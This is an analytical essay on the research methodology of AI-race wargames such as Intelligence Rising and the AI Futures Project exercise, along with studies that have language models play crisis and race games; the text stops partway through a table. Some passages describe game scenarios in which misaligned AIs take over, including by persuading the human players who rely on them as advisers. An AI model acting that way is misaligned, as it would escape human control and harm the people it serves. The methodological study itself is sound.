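| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 49% | 70% | 91% |
| 3 | 34% | 70% | 97% |

With three deploying teams, the same decisions by the same players lead to a good ending in 34, 70 or 97 per cent of sessions under different rules. The choice of rule depends on open technical questions, such as whether a misaligned system could do irreparable damage before other systems stopped it. Running more sessions cannot resolve these questions, so the danger of multipolar endings is something the designers put into the game.

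The number of teams that deploy depends on the rules as well as on play. Suppose one company would finish RTAI six months before another. If finishing dates fall at random within two-year turns, a turn would end between the two dates only 25 per cent of the time, and the game would record a tie in the other 75 per cent. With six-month turns, the leader would nearly always finish alone. The facilitator can also create a tie by announcing a basic research breakthrough as an independent discovery, which lets every company proceed at once.

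A researcher with a log of who deployed could recalculate the endings under each safety rule without running another session. The results would be valid only if the players would have made the same choices under the other rules. Teams have more reason to hold each other back when they know one unsafe system dooms everybody than when a single safe system could protect the world.

### What the facilitator decides

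Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios in Intelligence Rising rely on the facilitators' background knowledge, which has to cover AI research, business strategy and relations between great powers, because most decisions in the game are free-form policy actions. The three facilitators' listed experience is in universities and AI research institutes, which is good preparation for judging whether a research project would succeed, but less so for judging how Congress or the Chinese military would respond to it.

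The facilitators also differed slightly, for example in how they resolved the nationalisation of a company and how they decided whether an advanced AI system was safe enough. The paper describes these variations as small, but both rulings directly affect the main findings. Suppose one facilitator lets a US nationalisation succeed on a roll of 3 or more on an ordinary die, while another requires 5 or more. If each handles 15 attempts, we would expect ten nationalisations in the first facilitator's sessions and five in the second's. Two careful coders would record these figures accurately, and a reader might mistake the difference for greater respect for private property among the second group of players.

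Rulings also affect what players try next. If a US team's first attempt to audit a company fails, it may give up on audits, and another team may never think of them. A single ruling in the second turn can therefore change the next three turns, even if the facilitator rules consistently from then on.

The same three people helped design the game, ran all the sessions and interpreted the results. The authors say that the facilitators were "explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions". An invented case shows how one prior belief could enter the findings three times without any dishonesty. A designer who believes that races are dangerous writes a rule that lowers global stability after hostile acts. As facilitator, the same person decides in a borderline case that the rival has discovered a secret cyberattack, so stability falls. Later, when asked what recurred, that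 person remembers that races were destabilising.

The facilitators share lessons with each other, which is good practice for a teaching game because it gives clients a more consistent product. For research, though, it removes some of the best evidence about facilitator effects. If two facilitators once ruled differently on nationalisation and then adopted a common approach, their later sessions would agree more closely, which could look like proof that the pattern didn't depend on who ran the game.

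Researchers could start by comparing the sessions that each facilitator ran alone, but any difference could be due to the players. One facilitator works in Kansas and the others in England, so they may have met different groups. A simpler test needs no players. A researcher could take twenty moves from old sessions, with each team's scores at the time, and ask every facilitator to rule on all of them without conferring. A former diplomat or company executive could rule on the same moves. If the rulings differed mostly on nationalisation, for instance, readers would know to distrust the finding about nationalisation in particular.

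In future sessions, the organisers could leave the rulings to a white cell, a person or group whose only role is to adjudicate, while the facilitator still narrates and keeps time. Wargamers use white cells partly to avoid scepticism about the facilitator's objectivity, and a white cell that doesn't know the researchers' hypothesis would be better still. However, each session would need another expert or two.

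### Two sessions with different leaders

A facilitator or designer can also influence a session by telling players what sort of leader to play. An apparent example comes from a participant's account of two altered sessions of the AI Futures Project's exercise. In the first, called "Plan A", the US executive was far more competent and more worried about AI than the organisers expect the real one to be, and led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. In the second, called "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the competent and worried one, and considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. Most other players were meant to behave as people expected their real counterparts to. Humans easily won the first session, and the AIs easily won the second.

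The participant attributes the pattern to the United States having more leverage. It has far more computing power, so without a deal it can win the race if it accepts some risk of an AI takeover. China therefore has good reason to accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the benefits. In Plan A, China couldn't even persuade economic partners such as Brazil to support its counterproposal. In the second session, China could be ahead on safety and still have nothing to offer an American government and leading company that didn't care about a takeover.

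The argument is plausible, but the two sessions don't establish it. Chance decides the AI's goals, as it did in Adler's session, so luck may have given the humans an easier opponent in Plan A. In the second session, the AI sought power within some ethical limits, and the American companies' safety tests missed this because they mainly checked for flagrant misbehaviour. The exercise also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which gave China little time to act. Another person involved in the game thought the Chinese team could have been bolder, so a different Chinese player might have got a deal.

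Chance alone could easily produce this result. If humans won half of all sessions regardless of who led the United States or China, two sessions would give one win and one loss half the time. Ten sessions of each version would be more informative, though perhaps still not enough. If humans won eight sessions of one version and three of the other, a gap at least that large would occur by luck about 7 per cent of the time.

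The two sessions show that the game can end in an easy human victory, which is useful to know because the exercise so often reaches superintelligence. Further sessions could test the participant's claim about leverage. If it's right, giving China as much computing power as the United States should make its proposal for a pause more successful, while making the Chinese leader more eloquent shouldn't help much.

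The participant also doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the exercise. In the game, an AI can take over early by persuasion, before it is more persuasive than any human, because everyone with power has an AI adviser. How well this works depends on the facilitators' rulings and on how readily the other players give in. An organiser could test how much it matters by making persuasion half as effective in some sessions and seeing whether the AIs still win.

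### Changing one feature and holding the rest fixed

The remedy for all of these problems is to change one feature, keep everything else the same, and randomly assign groups to the two versions. The groups will still differ in many ways, but random assignment spreads those differences across both versions. *Wargaming as a Methodology* (Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer, 2021) argues that the guild-like communities around wargames have often resisted this sort of social science, and it advocates an approach that puts repetition, control and generalisable results first.

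Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer's model is the International Crisis Wargame, which they used to study whether cyber weapons make nuclear war more likely. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023) reports that 580 players in 115 teams took part in 11 locations, including the Naval War College, MIT, Thailand, Norway and Argentina. Each team of four to six played the cabinet of a fictional nuclear power, Our State, in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour over a border region. The teams responded to two crises, the second much more dangerous than the first. For each crisis, the team wrote a plan and chose from 16 possible actions, and each player filled in a survey on the reasons.

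Some teams learned that they had a cyber exploit, a way to disable the neighbour's control of its nuclear weapons. Some learned that the neighbour had a similar way into their own system. The researchers randomly gave each team both, one or neither of these, and the wording of the two handouts was almost the same. This design is efficient because every team helps to measure the effect of each. Of the 115 teams, 57 had the exploit and 58 did not, while 59 had the vulnerability and 56 did not.

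No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. In the second, nine of the 97 teams that played it did, and all nine had the exploit. They made up 21 per cent of the teams with only the exploit and 11 per cent of the teams with both the exploit and the vulnerability. Many scholars had expected the vulnerability to be the main danger, since a state that fears losing control of its weapons may use them first. Teams with only the vulnerability often said that it had made them more cautious, although some responded by letting junior commanders or automated systems launch the weapons. Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in one's own cyber weapons is more dangerous than fear of the other side's.

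Random assignment makes this convincing even with only nine cases. Roughly half of the teams had the exploit. If it had made no difference, the chance that all nine teams had it would be about 1 in 500, the same as nine coin tosses all landing heads. The gap between 21 and 11 per cent is much weaker evidence, since it amounts to two or three teams.

The experiment also shows how to separate the effect of a rule from what players would do without it. In the second crisis, a little over 30 per cent of the teams without the exploit still planned a cyberattack on the neighbour's nuclear controls. Among teams given the exploit, 82 per cent used it when they had no vulnerability and 92 per cent when they had one. Giving teams the exploit therefore explains most of these attacks, but a good number of teams thought of the attack on their own. The defections in Intelligence Rising have not been separated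 in this way.

In the first crisis, seven of 12 teams in Argentina put nuclear forces on alert, compared with two of 13 at one of the Naval War College events. But eight of the Argentine teams had the exploit and only four of the American teams did, so it is hard to separate the effect of the exploit from that of the location. The usual solution is to give every location an equal number of teams in each condition. The organisers of AI games could do the same with facilitators, for example by having each one run both versions of a rule equally often. A facilitator whose games tend to end in war would then affect both versions alike. The resemblance between one facilitator's sessions reduces the effective sample size of a plain count, but it would largely cancel out when the two versions are compared.

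Teams in the International Crisis Wargame had no opponent, and no adjudicator told them what their plans had achieved. Schneider and colleagues chose this design so that they could compare results directly. But the experiment shares the limits of RAND's fixed-crisis games and can't show how a rival would react to a cyberattack or how that reaction would change the next decision. One possible compromise is fixed adjudication, in which the outcomes of moves are settled beforehand. Schneider's *Maritime Crisis Stability War Game, 2021-2023* describes a later Hoover series with two moves and fixed adjudication. One set of conditions tests the structure of early-warning networks, and the other tests cyber vulnerabilities in nuclear platforms.

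For a race game, 115 teams would be hard to recruit. Even a series as long as Intelligence Rising's would provide only about 21 sessions per group in a two-way comparison, enough to detect only large effects. But some of the suspected rule effects, such as the effect of turn length on ties, should be large.

Adding realism to a game can make it harder to find the causes of a pattern in its outcomes. In RAND's *Space Competition and the Dynamics of Conflict*, researchers used AI methods to build a complex model of rivalry in space. The complexity gave their assessments more context but made it harder to isolate the conditions behind different patterns of interaction.

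### Fixed rules and changed assumptions

The other approach is to change features according to a plan. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, did this with a wargame about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In *The First Battle of the Next War*, Cancian and colleagues (2023) ran the game 24 times with the same rules. The rules determined combat results, such as how many anti-ship missiles the defenders intercepted, so the outcome didn't depend on a referee's opinion.

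The researchers first settled on a base case, their best guess about each side's forces and choices, and played it three times. They then changed the assumptions for the other 21 sessions, which the CSIS report groups into scenarios that include an optimistic one, a pessimistic one and one called "Taiwan Stands Alone". The three base-case sessions show how much the result varies when only the players' decisions and the dice change. According to Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis*, a summary of the study, the invasion failed quickly in two of them and more slowly in the third. If a changed assumption only turned a quick defeat into a slow one, the players' decisions or the dice could therefore explain the difference.

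In most scenarios, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion and Taiwan remained autonomous. Cancian and Heginbotham report that victory was costly for the Americans and their allies, who lost tens of thousands of troops as well as hundreds of aircraft and dozens of ships. Some lessons recurred across the 24 sessions, such as the vulnerability of surface ships, the importance of Taiwan's ground forces and the need for bases in Japan. In announcing the study's launch, CSIS listed these among the reasons for its recommendations.

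A lesson that holds through 21 changes in assumptions doesn't depend on any single one of them, but it may depend on a rule that stayed the same. If the rules make anti-ship missiles too accurate, surface ships will be vulnerable in all 24 sessions, and another 24 would repeat the error. Fixed rules let researchers compare sessions, and other experts can read and dispute them, but that doesn't make the rules correct. The report has a section on why its results differ from those of classified wargames. Professionals can study the same invasion and disagree about the outcome because they started from different rules.

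The 24 sessions varied so many assumptions that most combinations could have been played only once or a few times. That is sensible when rules determine the outcome of the fighting and the aim is to find out which assumptions matter. It would work less well for Intelligence Rising, where one session is a poor guide to what the next group would do.

The invasion happened in every session because CSIS wanted to study what followed it. The CSIS results therefore aren't comparable with those from Intelligence Rising, where players chose to invade in "around a third" of recent sessions.

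In a later game about a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, CSIS gave players more freedom but kept the calculations fixed. As the researchers explained at the launch of *Lights Out?* (2025), players made decisions for a week of the crisis, and models then calculated which ships were available, which got through and how their cargo affected Taiwan's energy supply. Players saw the results before making the next week's decisions, and this continued for 20 weeks of game time. An AI race game could use the same method for research progress and chip supply, and leave only the diplomacy to a facilitator's judgement.

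### When a strong rule is a fair one

Designers of these games can reasonably reply that a strong rule may represent a strong incentive. An aeroplane without engines comes down in a flight simulator because the programmers included gravity, and nobody dismisses the crash as an artefact. The United States does hold presidential elections every four years, and a government that signs an AI treaty really would have advisers who privately estimate its chances of cheating. A facilitator's secret question may be a reasonable stand-in for those advisers. A game without such pressures would be easier to analyse but would leave out the things that make AI policy difficult.

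This is right, but it means the conclusion rests on the evidence for the rule rather than on the sessions. The simulator's crashes are believable because physicists have tested gravity, and a thousand more simulated crashes wouldn't make gravity any more certain. If the safety roll produces the bad endings in Intelligence Rising, the case for worrying about several RTAI systems is only as strong as the technical case for the roll.

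The election rules are also only partly realistic. The calendar is accurate, but teams get only two policy actions per turn, so each campaign uses up an unusually large share of them. The designers made accumulating soft, hard and cyber power a way to win. Real governments want these kinds of power too, but a team may build up cyber power because the rules reward it rather than because it fears its rival. The designers could remove the reward in half of the sessions and see whether teams still build up cyber power.

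Some games have a rule that asks players whether they want to defect. Removing that rule gives a clearer answer if players keep defecting, because the rule then isn't the main cause. If they stop, the rule was necessary for defection in that game, but it could still represent a real temptation that the altered version leaves out.

A better test in that case is to vary the strength of the rule over the range that informed people consider realistic. Suppose experts disagree about whether inspectors would catch a secret AI project 30 or 80 per cent of the time. If teams defect in most sessions at both settings, the disagreement hardly affects the finding. If they defect in most sessions at 30 per cent but in almost none at 80, the finding depends on a number that engineers can investigate, for instance by hiding a training run and timing how long inspectors take to find it. RAND could run a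 similar test in Breakwater, its game about preventive attacks, by randomly assigning some teams to be told that AGI is one year away and others that it is five.

Players' reasons also help, if someone records them before the debrief. A team that attacked the leader because "it was the last turn anyway" was responding to the game's structure, while one that attacked because it expected to lose its independence was responding to a threat that a real government could also perceive. A count of endings would not distinguish the two attacks, but a short written question after each turn, like the surveys in the International Crisis Wargame, usually would.

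## How much depends on who plays?

A game with fair rules and consistent facilitators can still produce misleading counts if the players behave differently from the people they portray. In most sessions, students, researchers and analysts play the presidents and chief executives. If these players tend to attack a rival who is about to win, forty sessions will contain many attacks, whether or not real presidents would do the same.

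### The players of Intelligence Rising

Five of the 43 sessions that Gruetzemacher and colleagues report took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, a movement whose members try to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many of them work on risks from AI. Existing groups arranged the other 38 sessions: seven university courses, seven think tanks or NGOs, six student groups, six non-academic training courses, four AI companies, three academic groups, two insurance companies and three others. Half of these groups were made up of people on courses or in student societies. The list has no category for government departments, although two of the four teams in the game represent governments.

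Groups mostly heard about the game by word of mouth, so the players tended to come from circles already interested in AI strategy. Twenty-one sessions were held in Britain, eight were held online, and seven were held in the United States. The facilitators describe the players as mostly young, well educated and affluent, from Europe and North America.

Conference sessions had between 20 and 60 players, while other sessions usually had 8 to 12. The five conferences may therefore have supplied between a quarter and almost half of all players. They have little weight in a count of sessions but could strongly influence a facilitator's general impression of how players behave.

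At least 39 of the 43 sessions included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. In at least ten, more than half of the players worked in the field. In another 15, more than half were training for it, and another 14 included at least a couple of people from either group. The facilitators say their presence makes the players' actions more realistic, which is plausible for the company teams. Knowing about AI helps less with playing a Chinese minister or an American president. The facilitators noticed that players were more comfortable portraying Western actors than Chinese ones, and they doubt that a confident portrayal is necessarily accurate.

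### People who choose to play

Players are self-selected, so people who think the subject is silly stay away. A group that books a game about advanced AI usually already accepts that AI might become extremely powerful. Its members are likely to treat RTAI as the main prize from the first turn, which could inflate the number of races. A real cabinet would probably include several ministers who see AI as one issue among many, and a real board might prefer to sell the products it already has.

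Self-selection could also make governments seem more attentive than they are. Players who came to discuss AI still reacted slowly to it when they played governments. Ministers who hadn't chosen the subject might be slower still, even with civil servants to help them.

Paying clients have selected themselves even more strongly, since they think the game is worth the money. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report 22 paid and 17 unpaid sessions among the 38 held outside conferences. Those figures add up to 39 because they include a conference session in the United States in March 2023, which the appendix lists as paid. Of the 38, 21 were paid and 17 were unpaid.

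The university courses may offer a partial check on self-selection, since some students perhaps played only because the session was on the timetable. If those sessions had as many races as the ones enthusiasts arranged, self-selection would be a less convincing explanation for the races. Students on an AI policy course still chose the course, so a compulsory session in a class on another subject would be a better check.

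### Shared beliefs about AI risk

Shared beliefs are a separate problem from self-selection. Even if an organiser could require everyone who works on AI governance to play, most players would have read the same arguments about races and unsafe systems.

The clearest example is the team that championed AI safety in almost every session, perhaps because of its players' own views. One player with those views is enough. If 5 per cent of players would argue for safety in any role, 40 per cent of ten-person sessions would include at least one such player. If 40 per cent of players would, more than 99 per cent of sessions would include one. The finding may therefore mean only that people worried about AI safety were common among the players.

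Shared beliefs might also exaggerate the darker patterns. Many people who worry about AI also believe companies cut corners under competition and states cheat on treaties. A player who believes this and is assigned Microsoft may neglect safety because they think Microsoft would. The hypocrisy the facilitators saw in the companies would then partly reflect the players' opinion of those companies.

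No team delayed deploying RTAI over imminent safety concerns. If the players did what they themselves would have done, their worries about safety strengthen this finding, because people who cared less would presumably have been even less willing to wait. If they were portraying executives they consider reckless, their refusals reflect their opinion of executives. Facilitators could distinguish these cases by asking players in writing after the session, "Would you have waited?" and "Do you think the real company would have waited?"

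Players' shared beliefs can also keep an outcome from appearing in the data. Players frequently resisted the idea that one company could become rich enough to take control of the future. The facilitators suggest that this may be a realistic view of markets or a failure to imagine something extreme. Either way, the outcome would be rare partly because players found it implausible.

### Players who know the ending

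Someone who has played before knows that RTAI normally ends the session, that one unsafe system is enough to cause a bad ending, and that the facilitator may secretly offer a chance to break a treaty. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't report how many people played more than once. Even a few could matter, since one experienced player can explain the game to a whole team. If one player in twenty had played before, about 40 per cent of ten-person sessions would include at least one.

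Experienced players could inflate the number of thefts and attacks at the end of the game, because they know that the last turn is the last chance to stop the leader. They may build up cyber power from the start for the same reason. They could also make governments look faster than they are by regulating in the first turn, before a newcomer would see any need to. Real officials are like newcomers, since nobody has seen how the development of advanced AI ends.

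Players can also know how a game might go without having played it. The Swedish conference sessions took place on 21 and 22 April 2023, so people playing on the second day could have heard about the first. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, anyone who has read *AI 2027* already knows the starting position and one way the story might go. Organisers could ask players on arrival about earlier sessions and what they have read, then compare groups of newcomers with the rest.

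### A pool that changed over four years

The facilitators noticed that, over the years, players knew more about AI risk and became more confident in their roles. They say better-informed players concentrate on the harder parts of races and coordination. In earlier sessions, especially before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the first turns tended to be about data privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms.

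Twenty-seven of the 43 sessions took place before that release, so the pattern of government players still working on disinformation while companies pursued RTAI may come mainly from the early sessions. Describing all the sessions together would hide the change and be a poor guide to how people play now.

The mix of groups also changed. According to the appendix, university courses and student groups accounted for 10 of the 28 sessions before 2023 but only 3 of the 15 from 2023 on. Think tanks and NGOs went from 2 of 28 to 5 of 15. Suppose think tanks and NGOs invaded Taiwan in half of their sessions and all other groups did so in a tenth. We would expect invasions in 13 per cent of the early sessions and 23 per cent of the later ones, even if no type of group had changed its behaviour.

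The invasions in recent games could be due to the new rule for computing power, or equally to players who knew more about chips. Having a few new groups play under the old rules could separate these two explanations.

### Do different players get different results?

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that players' backgrounds significantly influenced their approach. People with technical backgrounds often focused on AI capabilities and research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to governance or markets. These are the facilitators' impressions, and they don't show whether the groups reached different endings.

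Coded records would help only if the differences were large. Suppose late attacks occurred in 8 of the 10 sessions with mostly working experts and in 5 of the 15 with mostly trainees. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about 4 per cent of the time. A smaller gap could easily be due to chance. The groups would also differ in other ways, such as their age and the year in which they played.

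A much simpler race game gives better evidence of how widely people vary. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) uses data from an experiment by Domingos and Han in which two players each run an AI company. In every round, each player chooses either Safe, which moves them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moves them forward 1.5 steps and earns more points that round whatever the rival does. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points.

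The winner may then lose everything. The chance of this is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent that the players know in advance. A winner who chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds under a maximum of 60 per cent has a 40 per cent chance of ending with nothing. The loser always keeps the points from the rounds.

On average, people chose Unsafe in 56 per cent of the first five rounds, but at every level of risk, individual players ranged from almost never choosing it to almost always choosing it. A mathematical model of which strategies would spread in a population predicts 98 per cent Unsafe play at the middle level of risk and 2 per cent at the highest, but Domingos and Han found no clear difference between those two levels among their human players.

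Pham and colleagues also found that the rival's previous move was the best predictor of a person's next one, so one reckless player can change how a cautious one behaves. If this also holds in games with four teams, a pool with slightly more reckless people could produce many more races, because each reckless team would influence the other three. Organisers also couldn't correct for an unusual pool just by adjusting the average, since what one type of player does would depend on who else is playing.

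The best test would be to give the same game to officials, students and members of the public, recruiting each group separately. Online games make this more practical because nobody has to bring the players together. Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues, who developed the online nuclear game SIGNAL, wrote about the approach in *Next-Generation Wargames* (2018). In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues cite that article as an example of a move towards large data sets and machine learning, which would address the small samples and limited generality of older wargames. Researchers would still need to record who the players are, because even a large sample can't show how officials differ from students if it includes only students.

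### Language models as another pool of players

Intelligence Rising took almost four years to reach 43 sessions. Researchers can run thousands of sessions with language models, and the same model can play every team. Such sessions are useful for studying models, which governments may increasingly consult, but that doesn't mean they can stand in for sessions with people. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), for example, compares how models play when the number of players, the length of the game or the chance to communicate changes. Its stated aim isn't to show that models behave like human decision-makers or states.

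Lamparth and colleagues compared models with people. They recruited 214 national security experts, who played in 48 teams as advisers to the US president. In the first move, a US aircraft carrier group faces a crowd of small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. In the second, a new AI-enabled weapon has misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The teams could choose from 21 actions over the two moves. Three OpenAI models played the same game, each writing the discussion for a whole team of six.

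GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16 of the 21 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. A match means that the difference in how often they chose an action wasn't statistically significant, which is a weak test with 48 human teams. For an action that half of the teams chose, the human figure is uncertain by about 14 percentage points in each direction, so a moderate difference could pass as a match. These models are also now old, so the results are weak evidence of what current ones would do.

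The simulated discussions were quite unlike the experts'. The characters made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the researchers told the model that the characters had to argue. Longer discussions led to more aggressive choices. The characters' backgrounds made no significant difference, and neither did describing all of them as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, so a researcher couldn't have used these models to find out how a different group of people would play.

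Newer models can respond strongly to descriptions of the players. In races with three to five companies, Pham and colleagues told GPT-5-nano how much risk each company's executive liked to take. When its company was in the lead, the model chose Unsafe 6 per cent of the time with cautious executives, 63 per cent with the boldest ones, and 20 per cent with no description. A researcher can therefore change the rate greatly by choosing the executives, and would need evidence about real executives to know which rate to believe.

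*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with American students in four simulations, about the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire. Each student group played a country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options. Every simulation except the wildfire had a second round. The models agreed with the students on 25 to 54 per cent of choices in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Random picks from menus of that size would match 17 to 33 per cent of the time, so the second-round agreement is about what chance would produce.

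These figures are hard to interpret because there seems to have been only one student group for each role. If a second group would have agreed with the first on half of the choices, a model that agreed on 54 per cent would be an excellent substitute, but nobody knows how often two groups would agree. The results also cannot be combined with Lamparth's to compare students with experts, because the two studies used different games.

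### Crises and races between models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with a total of 329 turns. In each turn, both models announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

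Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, and no model chose one. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. In the International Crisis Wargame, only nine of 97 human teams used nuclear weapons in the more dangerous crisis. But the games were very different. Payne's models played an opponent for an average of 11 turns in games with a deadline and 22 in games without one, so they had many more chances to use a nuclear weapon than a human team that wrote one plan.

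The results also depended on which model played and whether the game had a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. Its typical highest escalation rose from 175 to 900 on a scale that ends at 1,000. Anyone who had run only the games without deadlines would have called it cautious. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may explain part of the change. He considers such simulations useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

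Pham and colleagues tested seven models in the two-player AI race and compared them with 340 human players. The figures are the average share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds. The seventh model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
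| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seven models average about 51 per cent, close to the human figure, but the average falls to 32 per cent without the three Gemini models. An average over models depends on which ones the researcher includes, and there is no population of models from which to take a fair sample.

GPT-5.4-nano is the single model closest to the human average, but its sequences of moves were often different from people's. The researchers grouped the 760 sequences and found eleven common patterns, all of which occurred among the human players. About half of GPT-5.4-nano's sequences fitted none of them. Almost all of the two Claude models' sequences fell into just two patterns, both beginning with two Safe choices, so sixty games by one of these models are more like sixty games by one person than games by sixty people.

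A model may also fail to follow the game. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that wasn't among the seven. It correctly answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules, but only 22 per cent of those that asked it to update the state of the race after a move. When the researchers told the same game through different stories, the model's share of Unsafe choices changed by up to 34 percentage points. They call their findings exploratory, and larger models may do better. Any count from model-played sessions should still come with a similar test, because a model that has lost track of the race isn't responding to the incentives in the rules.

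### Why more runs don't remove a bias

More sessions shrink the standard error, but they leave bias untouched. Bias is the difference between the rate among the people or models who play and the rate among the people the researcher wants to know about. If *r* is the rate in the pool that plays and *n* is the number of independent sessions, then:

typical error = √(bias² + *r*(1 − *r*)/*n*)

Suppose officials would attack the leader in 40 per cent of sessions, and models do so in 50 per cent. An estimate of the officials' rate from 43 model sessions has a typical error of about 12.6 percentage points. With 10,000 sessions, the error is 10 points, and more sessions can't reduce it further. The larger series may also be more misleading. If half the sessions included an attack, the confidence interval would be 36 to 64 per cent for 43 sessions, which includes the officials' rate, and 49 to 51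 per cent for 10,000, which doesn't.

The same formula gives the number of sessions with officials that would be as accurate as an unlimited number with models.

| Bias of the models | Equivalent number of sessions with officials |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 6 |
| 10 points | 24 |
| 5 points | 96 |
| 2 points | 600 |

Using models would be well worthwhile if their bias were 2 points, but if it were 20, six afternoons of play with officials would be just as good. The size of the bias is unknown until some officials have played.

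Using several models doesn't solve the problem, because they may share a bias. Solopova and colleagues measured agreement among their six models with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for more than two coders. It was 0.41 for the models alone and 0.39 with the students included. The difference is tiny, but the models agreed often enough that they can't count as six independent opinions. Most of their explanations also stressed stability and cooperation, with little reasoning about how to defeat an opponent. The models may also have been trained on published accounts of AI races, as a model used for coding might have been, and those accounts could influence how they play.

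The formula applies to people as well. A hundred more sessions at effective altruism conferences would give a very precise estimate of how people at those conferences play. If the aim is to learn about governments, it would be better to run the next ten sessions of Intelligence Rising with serving officials, even though they would add little to the total number of sessions.

Model sessions are more promising for comparing two versions of a game. A bias shared by both versions cancels out, as a facilitator's habits do, but only if models and people respond to the change between versions in the same way. In Lamparth's wargame, the experts and all three models changed their choices when China became more aggressive. GPT-3.5 also reacted to how well the weapon's crew had been trained, which made no significant difference to the experts' choices. Researchers could use thousands of cheap model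 sessions to test fifty rule changes, such as the length of a turn or the limit on policy actions, and then try the few that matter most with human players.

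## Do frequencies across sessions say anything about real-world likelihoods?

With a good codebook, a dozen facilitators and serving officials as players, the organisers of an AI race game could report quite accurately how often officials race one another in the game. To estimate how likely governments are to race over AI, they would also need a starting scenario that will probably arise, rules that limit players about as much as law, money and technology limit governments, and players who choose as they would if the consequences were real.

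### The scenario comes first

A session can only show what players do once they are in its starting situation. If S is that situation and E is an event such as a war, the probability of the event is:

P(E) = P(S) × P(E | S) + P(not S) × P(E | not S)

A series of sessions can at best estimate P(E | S), the probability of the event given the starting situation. It provides no information about how likely that situation is or what would happen without it.

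The AI Futures Project's exercise, for example, starts with an American AI that writes software better than any human and a stolen copy running in China. Suppose China invades Taiwan in 30 per cent of sessions, and that this matches the real probability of an invasion from that starting position. If the world has a 20 per cent chance of reaching that position, this path adds 6 percentage points to the overall probability of an invasion. The other 80 per cent of possible futures could add anything from 0 to 80 points, so the overall probability could be anywhere from 6 to 86 per cent.

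Designers have good reasons to start from unlikely situations, which may be the ones governments have thought about least. CSIS was open about assuming an invasion in its Taiwan wargame in order to study what would follow, not whether one would happen. In a race game, the starting assumption is easier to forget because the story seems to run from the present to the end of the race.

No real situation will match the scenario exactly, either. American agents might steal a Chinese model, or three companies might be level with each other. A frequency is useful for these similar situations only if it stays about the same when the designers change such details. They could check this by starting some sessions without the theft.

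### Role-plays that forecast real decisions

Research on forecasting provides the best evidence that frequencies can be informative. In 1999, the New Zealand government split its electricity generator into three companies. Contact Energy, a private competitor, wanted to know how the market would behave afterwards, so its executives role-played the managers of the generating companies. The results differed so much from the executives' beliefs that the executives ignored them. One of the company's managers later said that the exercise had predicted what happened, and that ignoring it had been costly.

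Kesten Green (2002), who tells this story in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, wanted to know whether such successes were typical. He used six real conflicts, including a nurses' pay strike, a dispute between American football players and team owners, and an investment decision at a steel company. He or earlier researchers had described each conflict neutrally, stopping before the decision, and had disguised the people and organisations in most of the descriptions.

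Each participant read a description of one role, adopted it, and only then read about the conflict. Groups with one person in each role then met, usually for half an hour to an hour. In the nurses' dispute, two people played managers, two played union negotiators, and one played a mediator whom the sides had to accept if they couldn't agree within 30 minutes. At the end, the players chose from a list the decision their group had reached or, if they had run out of time, the one they thought it would have reached. Green counted this choice as a correct forecast if it matched what had really happened.

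The players were mostly students. Other participants read the same material and predicted the decision without role-playing, a method Green calls unaided judgement. Game theorists, who study strategic decisions mathematically, also made predictions. Across the six conflicts, 64 per cent of the role-play forecasts were correct, compared with 37 per cent for the game theorists and 28 per cent for unaided judgement. Random guessing would have been correct 27 per cent of the time.

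Much of the data came from earlier experiments by the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong. In a commentary, *Assessing Game Theory* (2002), Armstrong considered only the five conflicts in which people with opposing roles interacted. This excluded a case about a drug company's board, because nobody played the company's customers. Without it, the game theorists' accuracy fell to 28 per cent, while the role-plays were still right 61 per cent of the time.

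Some critics suspected that the conflicts were a bad match for game theory. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, therefore added three conflicts of kinds that game theorists had tried to forecast: a takeover battle between telephone companies, an employee's complaint about her pay grade, and a 1975 dispute that brought Iraq and Syria close to war over the water of the Euphrates. He calls the role-plays "simulated interaction." The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for all eight conflicts.

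| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest over government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
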